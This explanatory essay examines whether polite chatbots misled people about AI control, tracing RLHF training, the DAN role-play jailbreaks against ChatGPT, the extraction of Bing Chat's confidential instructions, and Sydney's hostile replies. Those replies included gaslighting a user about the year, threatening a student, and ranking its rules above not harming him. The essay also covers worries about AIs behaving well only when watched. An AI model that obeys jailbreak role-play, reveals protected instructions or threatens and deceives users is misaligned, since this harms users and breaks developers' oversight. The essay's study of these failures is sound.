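# Bing Chat's Sydney episode and the DAN jailbreaks: did public chatbot failures dispel an illusion of control?

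## How chatbots are trained to be polite, and the claim that politeness misled people

In February 2023 a user asked Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its search engine, when the film *Avatar* was showing. The chatbot's replies gave the year as 2022, disputed the user's corrections, and escalated to a series of angry demands.

Conversational AI was new to most people at the time, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only in November 2022. Bing Chat's hostile persona became known as Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the product. That same winter, ChatGPT users were sharing a family of prompts called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". A DAN prompt is a jailbreak, a deliberate attempt by a user to get a chatbot to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

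Some critics hold that polite chatbots created an illusion of control, making people believe AI was aligned, or under control, when it was not. Others answer that the Sydney and DAN failures happened in public, so the illusion cannot have lasted. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. The phrase "illusion of control" comes from psychology, where Ellen Langer used it in 1975 for people's tendency to expect more success in games of chance than the odds justify.

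### Where the manners come from

A chatbot begins as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its parameters (the numerical weights inside the network) until its predictions improve. Most of that text comes from the web. For example, about 85% of the three trillion word-fragments in Dolma, one of the few training collections whose contents are public, came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Whatever is common in the training text becomes common in the output, so a base model has no settled manner. It will continue a customer-service transcript politely and a forum quarrel rudely, and it may follow a question with more questions, since the web has many quizzes.

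Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write example dialogues in which an assistant answers well, and the model trains on them until it imitates them. OpenAI began this way with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. This step teaches the model to respond to a question by answering it in a helpful tone. The method is limited because the model has only the examples to copy.

Feedback training, usually called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), goes beyond the examples. People compare several answers to the same prompt and rank them. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that agrees with those rankings. The usual rule for turning two scores into a prediction is

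probability that raters prefer the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that raters prefer the first answer is 1/1.37, or 73%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. The training algorithm corrects the scores sharply when the raters' choice contradicts the prediction and slightly when it agrees. Once the reward model predicts people's choices well enough, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers that score highly.

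The training rule rewards only what raters like when they read an answer, with no term for truth or good intentions. In many respects that works well. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that in OpenAI's tests raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion. When working from a supplied text, InstructGPT added made-up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. A characteristic side effect of feedback training is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, trace it to the ratings, since people tend to prefer answers that match their own views.

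The last ingredient, hidden instructions, involves no training. These instructions, also called a system prompt, are text that the developer places before every conversation, out of the user's sight. They can give the chatbot a name, a tone and a list of subjects to avoid. They don't change the model's parameters, and they steer it in the same way as any other text in the conversation. For example, in OpenAI's tests, InstructGPT produced fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that request.

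This training takes far less computation than making the base model. Türkoğlu reports that the two fine-tuning stages for the largest InstructGPT models took about 65 units of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training, or less than 2%. (The figure leaves out the cost of paying people to write and rank answers.) The small share helps explain the critics' favourite picture of a chatbot, though it does not prove that the change is shallow. The picture shows a tentacled monster called the shoggoth, which stands for the base model, wearing a smiley-face mask, which stands for the feedback training.

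### The claim, step by step

Put as an argument, the illusion-of-control claim runs as follows:

1. Training makes the chatbot pleasant in ordinary use, that is, in conversations where the user is not trying to cause a failure.
2. People who meet the pleasant manner infer that the developers have the system under control.
3. The inference is unsound, because the training may leave the underlying problems in place.

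This is a reconstruction. The published statements each carry part of it, and they disagree about who was misled.

The fullest version of this claim is in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. It describes a "false sense of security problem", in which work on alignment might make systems "superficially appear aligned, without in fact having this property". Companies or regulators might then release systems that they would otherwise hold back. The paper's example is a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from human ratings, but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the raters. A technique might also really make today's systems safe and then fail on more capable ones, after society had stopped worrying. The paper describes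 what could happen and does not report that anyone has measured such a false sense of security.

Blunter statements appear on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. A commenter on *the case for a negative alignment tax*, a post which argues that some safety techniques also make systems more capable, wrote that "RLHF makes alignment worse by covering up any alignment failures". The commenter then expanded the remark into a separate post, *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*. It argues that RLHF "hides whatever problems" alignment researchers might otherwise have worked on, and that people who think it might solve alignment stop working on the real problem. Another forum post, *Knocking Down My AI Optimist Strawman*, accuses AI optimists of becoming "overly convinced of the AI's alignment and capabilities just from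 it acting apparently-nicely".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, make a similar case in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They count the *Avatar* exchange among their examples and argue that current methods can train only for "nice surface behavior". On their account, a chatbot that deeply wants to help and one with stranger drives that happen to coincide with helpfulness would behave the same in a typical conversation and differently only in unusual or high-pressure situations. They concede that language models are noisy evidence and that lessons from them may not carry over to smarter systems.

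A commenter under the *Strawman* post suggested, as a possible line of argument, that a released chatbot's niceness is little evidence of good alignment because companies will not release models that seem nasty. Suppose a released chatbot would look polite 99% of the time if it were well aligned and 98% of the time if it were badly aligned. Someone who began with even odds that it was well aligned should, after finding it polite, raise that probability from 50% to only slightly over 50%. The argument covers only behaviour that the company checked before release. Good conduct in situations nobody screened for is real evidence, and so is bad conduct, such as Bing Chat's angry outburst over cinema listings.

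The second step, about what people infer, is weakly supported. The forum posts describe AI optimists, who follow the field and have theories about it. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues come closest to discussing the general public. They expect feedback training to make chatbots seem like human agents, for example by saying "I'm sorry", and think it may give the public "misguided perceptions" and lead some users to misplace their trust. The prediction is reasonable, but they offer no survey to support it. It also concerns a somewhat different mistake, since a person can take a chatbot for a friend without having any view on whether its developers control it.

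The third step has critics too. In the thread under *the case for a negative alignment tax*, a defender of the post replied that, for current models, the charge that RLHF makes alignment worse "seems empirically false". The defender argued that GPT-4 was both more useful and better aligned than its base model, and that without such training a model might tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by alignment. The reply looks right if alignment means how a given model behaves now, but the critics are asking whether humanity can direct far more powerful systems, and GPT-4's good behavior settles very little about that.

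### Christiano's defence

The best-known reply to the critics came in January 2023, a few weeks before Bing Chat's outbursts, from one of the people who developed RLHF. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) defends that work. He thought the simplest plausible route to alignment was to have people judge what a model does and train it towards what they judge well. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well until it could safely misbehave. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought the whole approach impractical for more mundane reasons, chiefly the expense of human judgements. He argued that someone had to build the basic version before others would take its deeper flaws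 seriously.

He granted, in response to the charge that RLHF covers up problems, that some things "look fine but are actually bad", but he argued that researchers can still study them. Anyone can train a model without feedback, or give it a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He also argued that feedback training makes it easier to produce realistic failures for study.

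Christiano was less patient with the "false sense of security" objection. He argued that a company facing a problem RLHF can fix will apply RLHF later or use a cruder patch, so the objection rests on "an unreasonably optimistic model about how superficial problems force people into pursuing deep fixes". He and the critics disagree about whether visibly bad behaviour in chatbots would lead people to look for the cause. Christiano assumes they would correct the behaviour and carry on.

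His defence is narrow. He rejected any "vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment, and he thought that people overrate how much RLHF changes a system compared with other training methods. He wrote that imitating good examples works nearly as well. If so, chatbots would have been polite even without RLHF, and the illusion-of-control claim applies better to assistant training in general. His argument is about researchers and companies and does not address what ordinary users believed, so it does not affect the second step of the reconstruction.

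### What public failures could show

Guest and colleagues thought that Microsoft could have used existing techniques, RLHF in particular, to make Bing Chat less blatantly misaligned, but that it may have been good for the world that it did not. They wrote that the episode made alignment concerns more widely known "without causing much harm". On that view, Bing Chat was a warning shot, a failure too small to do great harm but alarming enough to change what people do about a larger risk.

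*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, another forum post, makes the same case more enthusiastically. It credits Bing Chat with causing a media furore and apparently changing the minds of some sceptics of AI risk, such as Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Russ Roberts, who hosts the podcast *EconTalk*. The post acknowledges that it is not based on a systematic review of public reaction, and it attributes Marcus's shift mainly to how hastily OpenAI and Microsoft released their products.

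The counterclaim that the public failures showed everyone the problem is compatible with more of the original claim than its supporters tend to notice. If a rude chatbot can alert people to the problem, then presumably polite ones had left them unaware of it. Both sides could be right about different people or different months. The counterclaim also combines three questions that need different evidence.

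Whether the politeness was brittle is a technical question, and transcripts and facts about training can settle much of it. DAN users were trying to cause a failure, and their success shows that a determined person could get round ChatGPT's refusals. The *Avatar* exchange began as ordinary use, with someone looking for a film. Bing Chat's hostility there is a worse sign about its everyday manners, but it is less useful for judging how the chatbot would hold up against an attacker.

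Press coverage and opinion polls can help show whether people noticed the failures. A failure noticed only by a few thousand enthusiasts on a forum would not change most users' impressions.

People who saw Bing Chat fail did not necessarily conclude that alignment is hard. A reader of the transcripts might decide that Microsoft had rushed, that users had provoked the chatbot, or that a software update would fix the problem. Other failures have misled people in the opposite direction from the one critics feared. According to *AI Awareness through Interaction with Blatantly Alien Models*, a forum post in favour of letting the public see how strange these systems are, GPT-4's silly mistakes helped people realise how brittle it was, but many of them concluded that it was stupid. Someone who thinks a chatbot is stupid no longer believes in its polish, but has no particular reason to worry about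 who controls the next one.

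## November 2022 to February 2023: ChatGPT's launch and the DAN prompts

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and it reached a million users in five days. Few people inside the company had expected much of it. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, some employees in safety roles did not notice the launch, and the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week.

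In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) warned users that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that its answers could change if a user reworded a question or tried it again. The company ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits and particularly asked for harmful answers that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions". So it was already treating ordinary and adversarial use as separate problems, and it gave priority to ordinary use.

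Many users were more interested in adversarial prompts. The Verge reported on the chatbot on 1 December, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Chatbot Can Explain Code and Write Sitcom Scripts* relayed the story with "Still Easily Tricked" in the headline. That same week, Popular Science's *OpenAI's new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* praised ChatGPT for avoiding controversy but warned that people could manipulate it into giving dangerous answers. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of Lawfare, a site about law and national security, found that it resisted well when he asked it for antisemitic material, but then found that tricking it was "not very difficult".

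The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the problem to launch day in its entry *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease*. The entry collects eleven reports, including 2022 articles from Bloomberg, the Intercept, the New Statesman and the Times of London that appeared before DAN was known outside one forum. The Times reported that the chatbot could give tips on building bombs and stealing cars.

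### The numbered versions

DAN began on Reddit in December 2022. Know Your Meme dates the first instructions to 15 December. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traced the idea to a 22-year-old college student identified only as Walker. He asked ChatGPT to play a character without OpenAI's restrictions. In character, ChatGPT blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's assassination and called its thoughts on Hitler "complex and multifaceted".

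Walker told Getahun (2023, *Breaking ChatGPT*) that he spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt. He had seen other users making deliberately evil versions of the chatbot and wanted a neutral one, partly because he thought ChatGPT's restrictions blocked some harmless material. His post rose to the top of the ChatGPT forum but attracted little notice elsewhere.

Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected OpenAI had blocked it, reworded it until it worked again, and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0 appeared on 4 February 2023 and went viral. DAN 6.0 was already out when Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* likened the exchange between users and OpenAI to an arms race.

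The general press picked up DAN two days after version 5.0. CNBC's reporters tried the prompt themselves for *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023), published on 6 February. ChatGPT declined to give three reasons why Donald Trump was a positive role model, while the DAN character gave them readily. The character also wrote a violent haiku but refused to make it more violent, and after a few more questions the usual restrictions came back. CNBC concluded that the jailbreak worked "sporadically at best". Insider published Getahun's interviews on 12 February, and the Washington Post followed two days later. In *ChatGPT's evil twin 'DAN' shows the dark side of AI*, Tom's Guide considered DAN more serious than Bing Chat's declarations of love.

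There is little data on how many people tried a DAN prompt. The ChatGPT forum had nearly 200,000 subscribers when CNBC wrote about it, but much of the talk there was about harmless uses. Getahun put the number of people building their own versions of DAN in the dozens, which leaves out everyone who copied a prompt without changing it.

OpenAI said little about DAN. It declined to comment to the Washington Post and did not immediately answer CNBC or Insider. But its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the Post in December that the company was updating the model weekly. MIT Technology Review's history of ChatGPT, in a passage Willison quoted in March, described how OpenAI's researchers set one chatbot to attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, hoping it would learn to ignore them.

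By April a spokesperson was saying that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from the results (Fortune, 2023). In May, *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023) listed OpenAI among the companies that had agreed to provide their models for testing. Sean McGregor, who founded the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, told Getahun that OpenAI was treating the chatbot as "a data operation", with jailbreakers supplying the examples.

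### Why trained refusals leave gaps

Refusals fail partly because raters judge only a sample of what people will eventually ask. OpenAI's trainers ranked answers to requests from their own conversations with the chatbot, and the reward model has to extend those rankings to requests from millions of other users. Its scores are most reliable for requests like those in the sample and closer to guesses for unusual ones.

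Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that conversations after release are not guaranteed to match those in the training data. Long conversations are expensive to rate, so a company on a budget will tend to collect fewer of them, and feedback training will tend to work less well on them.

Another reason is that training makes a bad answer unlikely without removing the model's ability to give it. The ability came with the base model, and feedback training has no step that deletes it. Developers also usually penalise the model for straying far from its starting point, since without such a penalty it often learns to produce nonsense. Casper and colleagues describe a way of viewing this kind of training in which the base model supplies the starting odds and the reward model adjusts them. In the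 idealised case the adjustment is

odds of the bad answer after training = odds before training × e^−(score gap)

The score gap is how far below a refusal the reward model scores the harmful answer, in units that depend on the strength of the penalty. If the starting model would give a harmful answer one time in five (odds of 0.25) and the gap is 6, the odds fall to about 0.0006, or one harmful answer in roughly 1,600.

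If the same request arrives as part of a role-play, the odds of a harmful answer before training might be 9, because the starting model was trained on a great deal of fiction and stays in character easily. The reward model was trained on few comparisons like this one and might score the harmful answer only 2 points below a refusal. The odds after training are then about 1.2, so the harmful answer is more likely than not. These numbers are invented and real training only approximates the formula, but DAN users found the same pattern. No finite score gap brings the odds to zero, which matters for a product with a million users who can each try again.

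Casper and colleagues sort the weaknesses of RLHF into tractable problems, which better versions of the method could fix, and fundamental ones, which require other methods. They class vulnerability to jailbreaks as tractable. One of the fundamental problems is that a model can behave badly after release even if every score in its training was correct, because it encounters situations that its training did not cover. This could happen during ordinary use, such as looking up cinema times. They advise using several kinds of protection with different weaknesses and not relying heavily on RLHF.

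### Scott Alexander's three complaints

In December 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten is widely read by people who worry about AI risk, made the first prominent argument that these failures mattered beyond OpenAI's reputation. He wrote that "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs". He argued that OpenAI had badly wanted a chatbot that journalists could not trick into saying offensive things, and that some very capable people had tried the best techniques they knew and failed.

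His first complaint was that RLHF doesn't work very well. He compared ChatGPT with a project at Redwood Research, a safety research group that had tried to train a story-writing model never to produce violent scenes. The group had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that each further 6,000 might halve it again without ever bringing it to zero. On that guess, ten halvings would take 60,000 examples and cut the failure rate to about a thousandth of the original. If one in ten attempts to get a bad output had succeeded at the start, a million users trying once each would still get about a hundred.

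Alexander also found the failures odd. ChatGPT would refuse a request in plain English and then answer it in a strange format, which no human would do. It could also explain, in the voice of Eliezer Yudkowsky, why its behaviour was wrong, and then continue anyway. Alexander took this as evidence against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would behave well because it understood what its makers wanted. He had, however, heard rumours that more intelligent models did a little better.

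The second complaint was that RLHF can be harmful even when it works. Alexander supposed that raters wanted answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive, and he gave examples of those aims conflicting. When ChatGPT lacked an answer, it made one up to sound helpful. When he asked about the average heights of men and women, it avoided the true answer, apparently because the question resembled an offensive one. He thought careless training would push a chatbot in circles, since punishing unhelpful answers encourages false ones and punishing false answers encourages offensive ones.

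Finally, he argued that a smart enough AI could get around the training by behaving well while people were watching and badly later. He said ChatGPT was too dumb to do this.

The three complaints rest on different kinds of evidence. Jailbreaks support the claim that RLHF works poorly. The invented answers and the evasion about height came in response to ordinary questions, so they are better evidence about everyday use than DAN is. By Alexander's own account, ChatGPT's behaviour doesn't directly support the worry about AIs that pretend, so the failures of 2022 are not a reason to believe it, though it could still be correct.

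One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that OpenAI could have prevented unwanted content by leaving it out of the training data, but conceded that researchers wanted an enormous amount of text and did not want to spend their time reviewing it. That makes the lack of control partly a result of how much work control would take, although a company that cannot do that work is not in a much better position than one that doesn't know how to control its product.

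Alexander expected OpenAI to "probably solve its immediate PR problem". He thought its chatbots might reach the usual standard of computer security, where intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can break in and everyone else uses the product as intended. (Some of the leading models of 2026 fit that description much better than others.) He feared such a fix would remove the incentive to look for a better method until something worse went wrong. Christiano made much the same forecast a month later in his defence of RLHF, but did not blame RLHF for it.

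### Accidents and attacks

About a year later, *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* argued that the alarm over jailbreaks was misplaced. It was written by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, and the philosopher Seth Lazar. They note that the earlier GPT-3 could produce a bigoted story from an innocent opening line that mentioned Muslims, and that Meta withdrew its science chatbot Galactica within days in November 2022 because it tended to produce biased nonsense. They argue that RLHF largely solved the problem of toxic answers to unsuspecting users, which made it possible for OpenAI to sell a chatbot to the public. Jailbreaks do not happen by accident, and they think it "silly" to blame the developer when a user tricks a chatbot into an insult.

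They say alignment training was never going to be enough to stop a determined opponent. A government can train its own model, and a scammer with a small budget can pay someone to remove the refusals from a model whose parameters are public. The defence has to be elsewhere, such as in the software that attackers might target or the social networks where they would post disinformation.

That leaves casual misusers, such as a teenager who wants help with bullying. Narayanan and colleagues think refusals are useful against them alongside other protections, because the company runs the product and can watch for abuse and block accounts. They compare a plain chatbot to content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little harm. They would not rely on alignment training for a chatbot with access to someone's email, which is more like software security, where one failure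 can do serious harm.

DAN complicates the part about casual misusers. Walker needed some ingenuity to write the prompt, but anyone could copy it, so for a while one student's afternoon of work gave every reader of the forum a way past the refusals. But OpenAI could change the product centrally, and the prompt stopped working reliably within days. CNBC's patchy results in February suggest that by then casual users could still get past the refusals, but not consistently.

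Narayanan and colleagues also agree with Alexander more than the tone of their essay suggests. They advise readers not to "put any stock in model alignment" against catastrophic risks unless there are fundamental breakthroughs. Alexander was appalled that the leading companies had nothing better, whereas Narayanan and colleagues thought nobody should have been counting on it. They address Alexander's last worry, an AI that misbehaves on its own, only in a footnote. They argue that society will have to prepare for malicious people using AI well before it has to prepare for a rogue AI, so it doesn't matter whether alignment training would stop one. This argument works only if the defences built against people are also good enough against the AI.

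### Was ordinary use already safe?

The 2023 forum post *Is behavioral safety "solved" in non-adversarial conditions?* defined "behaviorally safe" as not doing obviously bad things such as lying, stealing, breaking the law or promoting hate. Non-adversarial conditions meant a typical user acting in good faith within simple guidelines, and "solved" meant that failures would be vanishingly rare or easy to patch.

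The author's gut feeling was yes. Bing Chat was the notable exception, and the author accepted a popular explanation that Microsoft had skimped on its RLHF. Every other example of misbehaviour the author had heard of since February 2023 came from adversarial prompting.

A commenter, __RicG__, replied that the answer was "obviously no", because OpenAI had meant RLHF to make its models say true things and they still constantly stated falsehoods. This persuaded the author, who added a note to the post reversing its conclusion. The author had learned not to use chatbots where accuracy mattered, and so had stopped noticing their invented answers. The author would trust a current model to be friendly to a grandmother, but not to tell her the truth.

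Another commenter objected to the reversal, because lying requires knowing better and a confused answer may be the best a model can do. This commenter thought the loss of calibration was stronger evidence. When a calibrated model gives an answer 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated, and OpenAI found that feedback training made its calibration worse. In that respect, training took away a kind of honesty the model already had. __RicG__ replied that GPT models often said they didn't know something and then explained it at length when pressed, so they seemed able to say more than they first did.

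Others questioned the test itself. One argued that well-meaning users will sometimes accidentally make requests that the training didn't cover, and that nobody had seen enough conversations to know how often. The original answer had relied on the absence of bad examples, which is weak evidence when most private conversations go unreported. That absence carries some weight for failures as conspicuous as Bing Chat's, though, because people tend to post those.

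DAN contributes very little to this debate, because the prompts would very probably have worked even if ChatGPT had behaved perfectly towards everyone who used it in good faith. Casper and colleagues note that even systems with superhuman skill can fail catastrophically against opponents designed to exploit them. When ChatGPT played DAN, it was still doing what the user had asked, with fewer restrictions. The Washington Post called the chatbot more of a people-pleaser than a rule-follower, which is a fair description of a system whose training rewarded both pleasing people and refusing them. Its eagerness to please led it to break its rules.

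DAN is much better evidence about control. OpenAI had set rules for ChatGPT, and for more than two months students and hobbyists kept finding ways around them for fun. Anyone who had inferred from ChatGPT's politeness that OpenAI could make it follow those rules had good reason to reconsider.

The DAN writers who spoke to Getahun generally agreed that some filters should exist but complained that OpenAI had made ChatGPT too restrictive. David Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, fully agreed that the company should be responsible for its model but thought it had gone too far. Christiano had warned, in a passage that Stephen Casper quoted with approval on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people frustrated by very cautious chatbots might come to think of alignment as "making AI systems inoffensive" and turn against the whole idea.

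## November 2022 to March 2023: what Bing Chat said and what Microsoft did

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Gupta wrote that it "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that no one would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Gupta then brought up sharing screenshots, and it called Gupta "either delusional or paranoid".

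Another forum user wrote that the bot needed to be "removed or fixed completely", according to the news site Semafor. The Microsoft representative on the forum did not seem to know what the complaint was about, and asked whether it concerned Bing. The thread then stayed on a public website for almost three months before Ben Schmidt, who works for the data-mapping firm Nomic, drew attention to it on 20 February 2023. By then, users in the United States had been getting similar replies for about two weeks.

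Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, covered the thread for Fortune but could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on them. Gary Marcus first thought the thread must be a hoax, because otherwise Microsoft had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave and had launched it anyway. He then decided that it was real. The date is a good reason to agree with him, since Gupta posted the thread before the public had heard of Sydney, and a hoaxer would have had to invent the manner that hundreds of screenshots later made famous.

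Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, tweeted in February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" about such behaviour. He then conceded that his team's analysis seemed to have missed a few complaints. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes replies from Gupta's thread, including "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

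Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* added in its headline that "no one noticed". Gupta's complaint was publicly available online, but it changed nobody's mind about AI until journalists in New York and Washington had their own stories to compare it with. This matters for the argument that public failures dispelled the illusion of control.

### The safety review that came late

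When the thread surfaced, Microsoft told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Microsoft did not mention GPT-4, which OpenAI would release in March 2023. Microsoft changed its account of the Indian tests sixteen months later, and OpenAI's part in them became an issue in the fight over who should run OpenAI.

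Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed new models through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which is separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft has described this process, which dates from 2021, as a "comprehensive pre-release review process focused on AI safety and alignment". In June 2024 the New York Times reported claims by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that April (Roose, 2024). He said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that the safety board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop a wider release.

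Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and his denial still appears in the early version of the article that the NZ Herald reprinted. After publication Microsoft reversed itself, and Shaw said that Bing had "mixed in results" from an early form of GPT-4 in a small trial. He also said that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

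The confirmation dates from June 2024 and is fairly narrow. Shaw did not say that Gupta had been talking to GPT-4, and "mixed in" suggests that other models wrote some of the answers. He also did not address Kokotajlo's claim that strange reports had reached the safety board. If that claim is right, Parakhin missed more than a few forum posts when he claimed "zero negative feedback", because people reviewing safety for his own company had heard about the problem.

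Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about the tests. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, lists this among the reasons they came to distrust him before they briefly removed him in November 2023. Altman had also told them in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

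In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in their New Yorker investigation of Altman that an employee had taken the director Tasha McCauley aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed her and the other directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter was "kind of completely ignored". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the investigation in *OpenAI #16*.

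People inside OpenAI disagreed more about what skipping the review implied than about how dangerous the tests were. A month after the New Yorker article, Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said that the model itself had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

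Her point about precedent seems right. A rude search assistant did little harm to Gupta, but the illusion-of-control claim is about what people infer about developers, and a developer's control over a product depends on its procedures as well as how it trains the model. Here the companies had a review process, Microsoft tested the model on the public without going through it, and the people with formal authority over OpenAI found out by accident.

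In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the main launch to go slowly in building GPT-4 into Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time, but Microsoft went ahead. The Tribune relayed the story in *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. The warning makes it unlikely that the February failures surprised everyone, though it doesn't show how hostile OpenAI expected the answers to be.

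### The launch and the hidden instructions

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and began admitting people from a waiting list the same day. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had together studied the potential harms. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said only that it ran on a "next-generation model". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed that this was the model Bing had been using.

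Errors turned up in the launch demonstration itself. Dmitri Brereton checked the examples and found that the chatbot had made up many of the figures in a comparison of the clothing companies Gap and Lululemon. It gave Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65 when the company had reported $2.00. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, was baffled that nobody at Microsoft had checked. (He had to apologise for one item on his own list. The chatbot had mentioned the short cord of a vacuum cleaner, Willison repeated that the machine was cordless, and it turned out that a version with a cord existed.)

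On 8 February Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, did the same the next day and posted the result on Twitter. The instructions called the chatbot Sydney and told it not to disclose that name. Its answers were to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and not "vague, controversial or off-topic". If a user asked for its rules, it was to decline because they were "confidential and permanent".

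The text alone did not prove that these were Bing Chat's real instructions, because a language model can invent such a document as easily as it invents earnings figures. But several people obtained nearly the same wording in different ways, which would be unlikely if the chatbot had made it up. On 14 February Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, confirmed to The Verge that the instructions were genuine.

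This makes the leak one of the few failures of those weeks that Microsoft confirmed in detail. It resembles the DAN jailbreaks in that Liu and von Hagen tried to make the chatbot break a rule and succeeded. Microsoft had written down exactly what it wanted kept secret, but the information stayed secret for only one day.

### The hostile conversations

The quarrel over *Avatar* took place on 12 February. A Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where the film was showing, then specified the new one, *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The chatbot answered that the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. Asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot apologised for its mistake, wrongly corrected the year to 2022, and said the user would have to wait about ten months.

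Bing Chat then defended the error. When the user's phone showed 2023, it suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. It complained that the user was wasting its time and denied that it sounded aggressive ("I sound assertive"). Eventually it wrote, "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot." Its last reply asked the user to admit the mistake and apologise, drop the argument, or start again "with a better attitude", and Bing supplied buttons for the first two. Most of these messages ended with a smiling emoji.

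Another user, yaosio, told the chatbot that it could not remember earlier conversations. It responded with a long lament about its lost memories that included the question "Why do I have to be Bing Search?"

Five days after publishing the chatbot's instructions, von Hagen asked it for its honest opinion of him and which mattered more, protecting its rules from him or not harming him. It searched the web, found his tweets about the leak, and described him as intelligent but a potential threat. It wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you", then added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". It said it would report him to the authorities if he hacked it again. His question had supplied the choice between rules and harm, so the answer was less spontaneous than it looked in headlines. Most people would still expect a search engine to choose not harming him. The chatbot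 could not have carried out any such threat, since its instructions limited it to the chat box.

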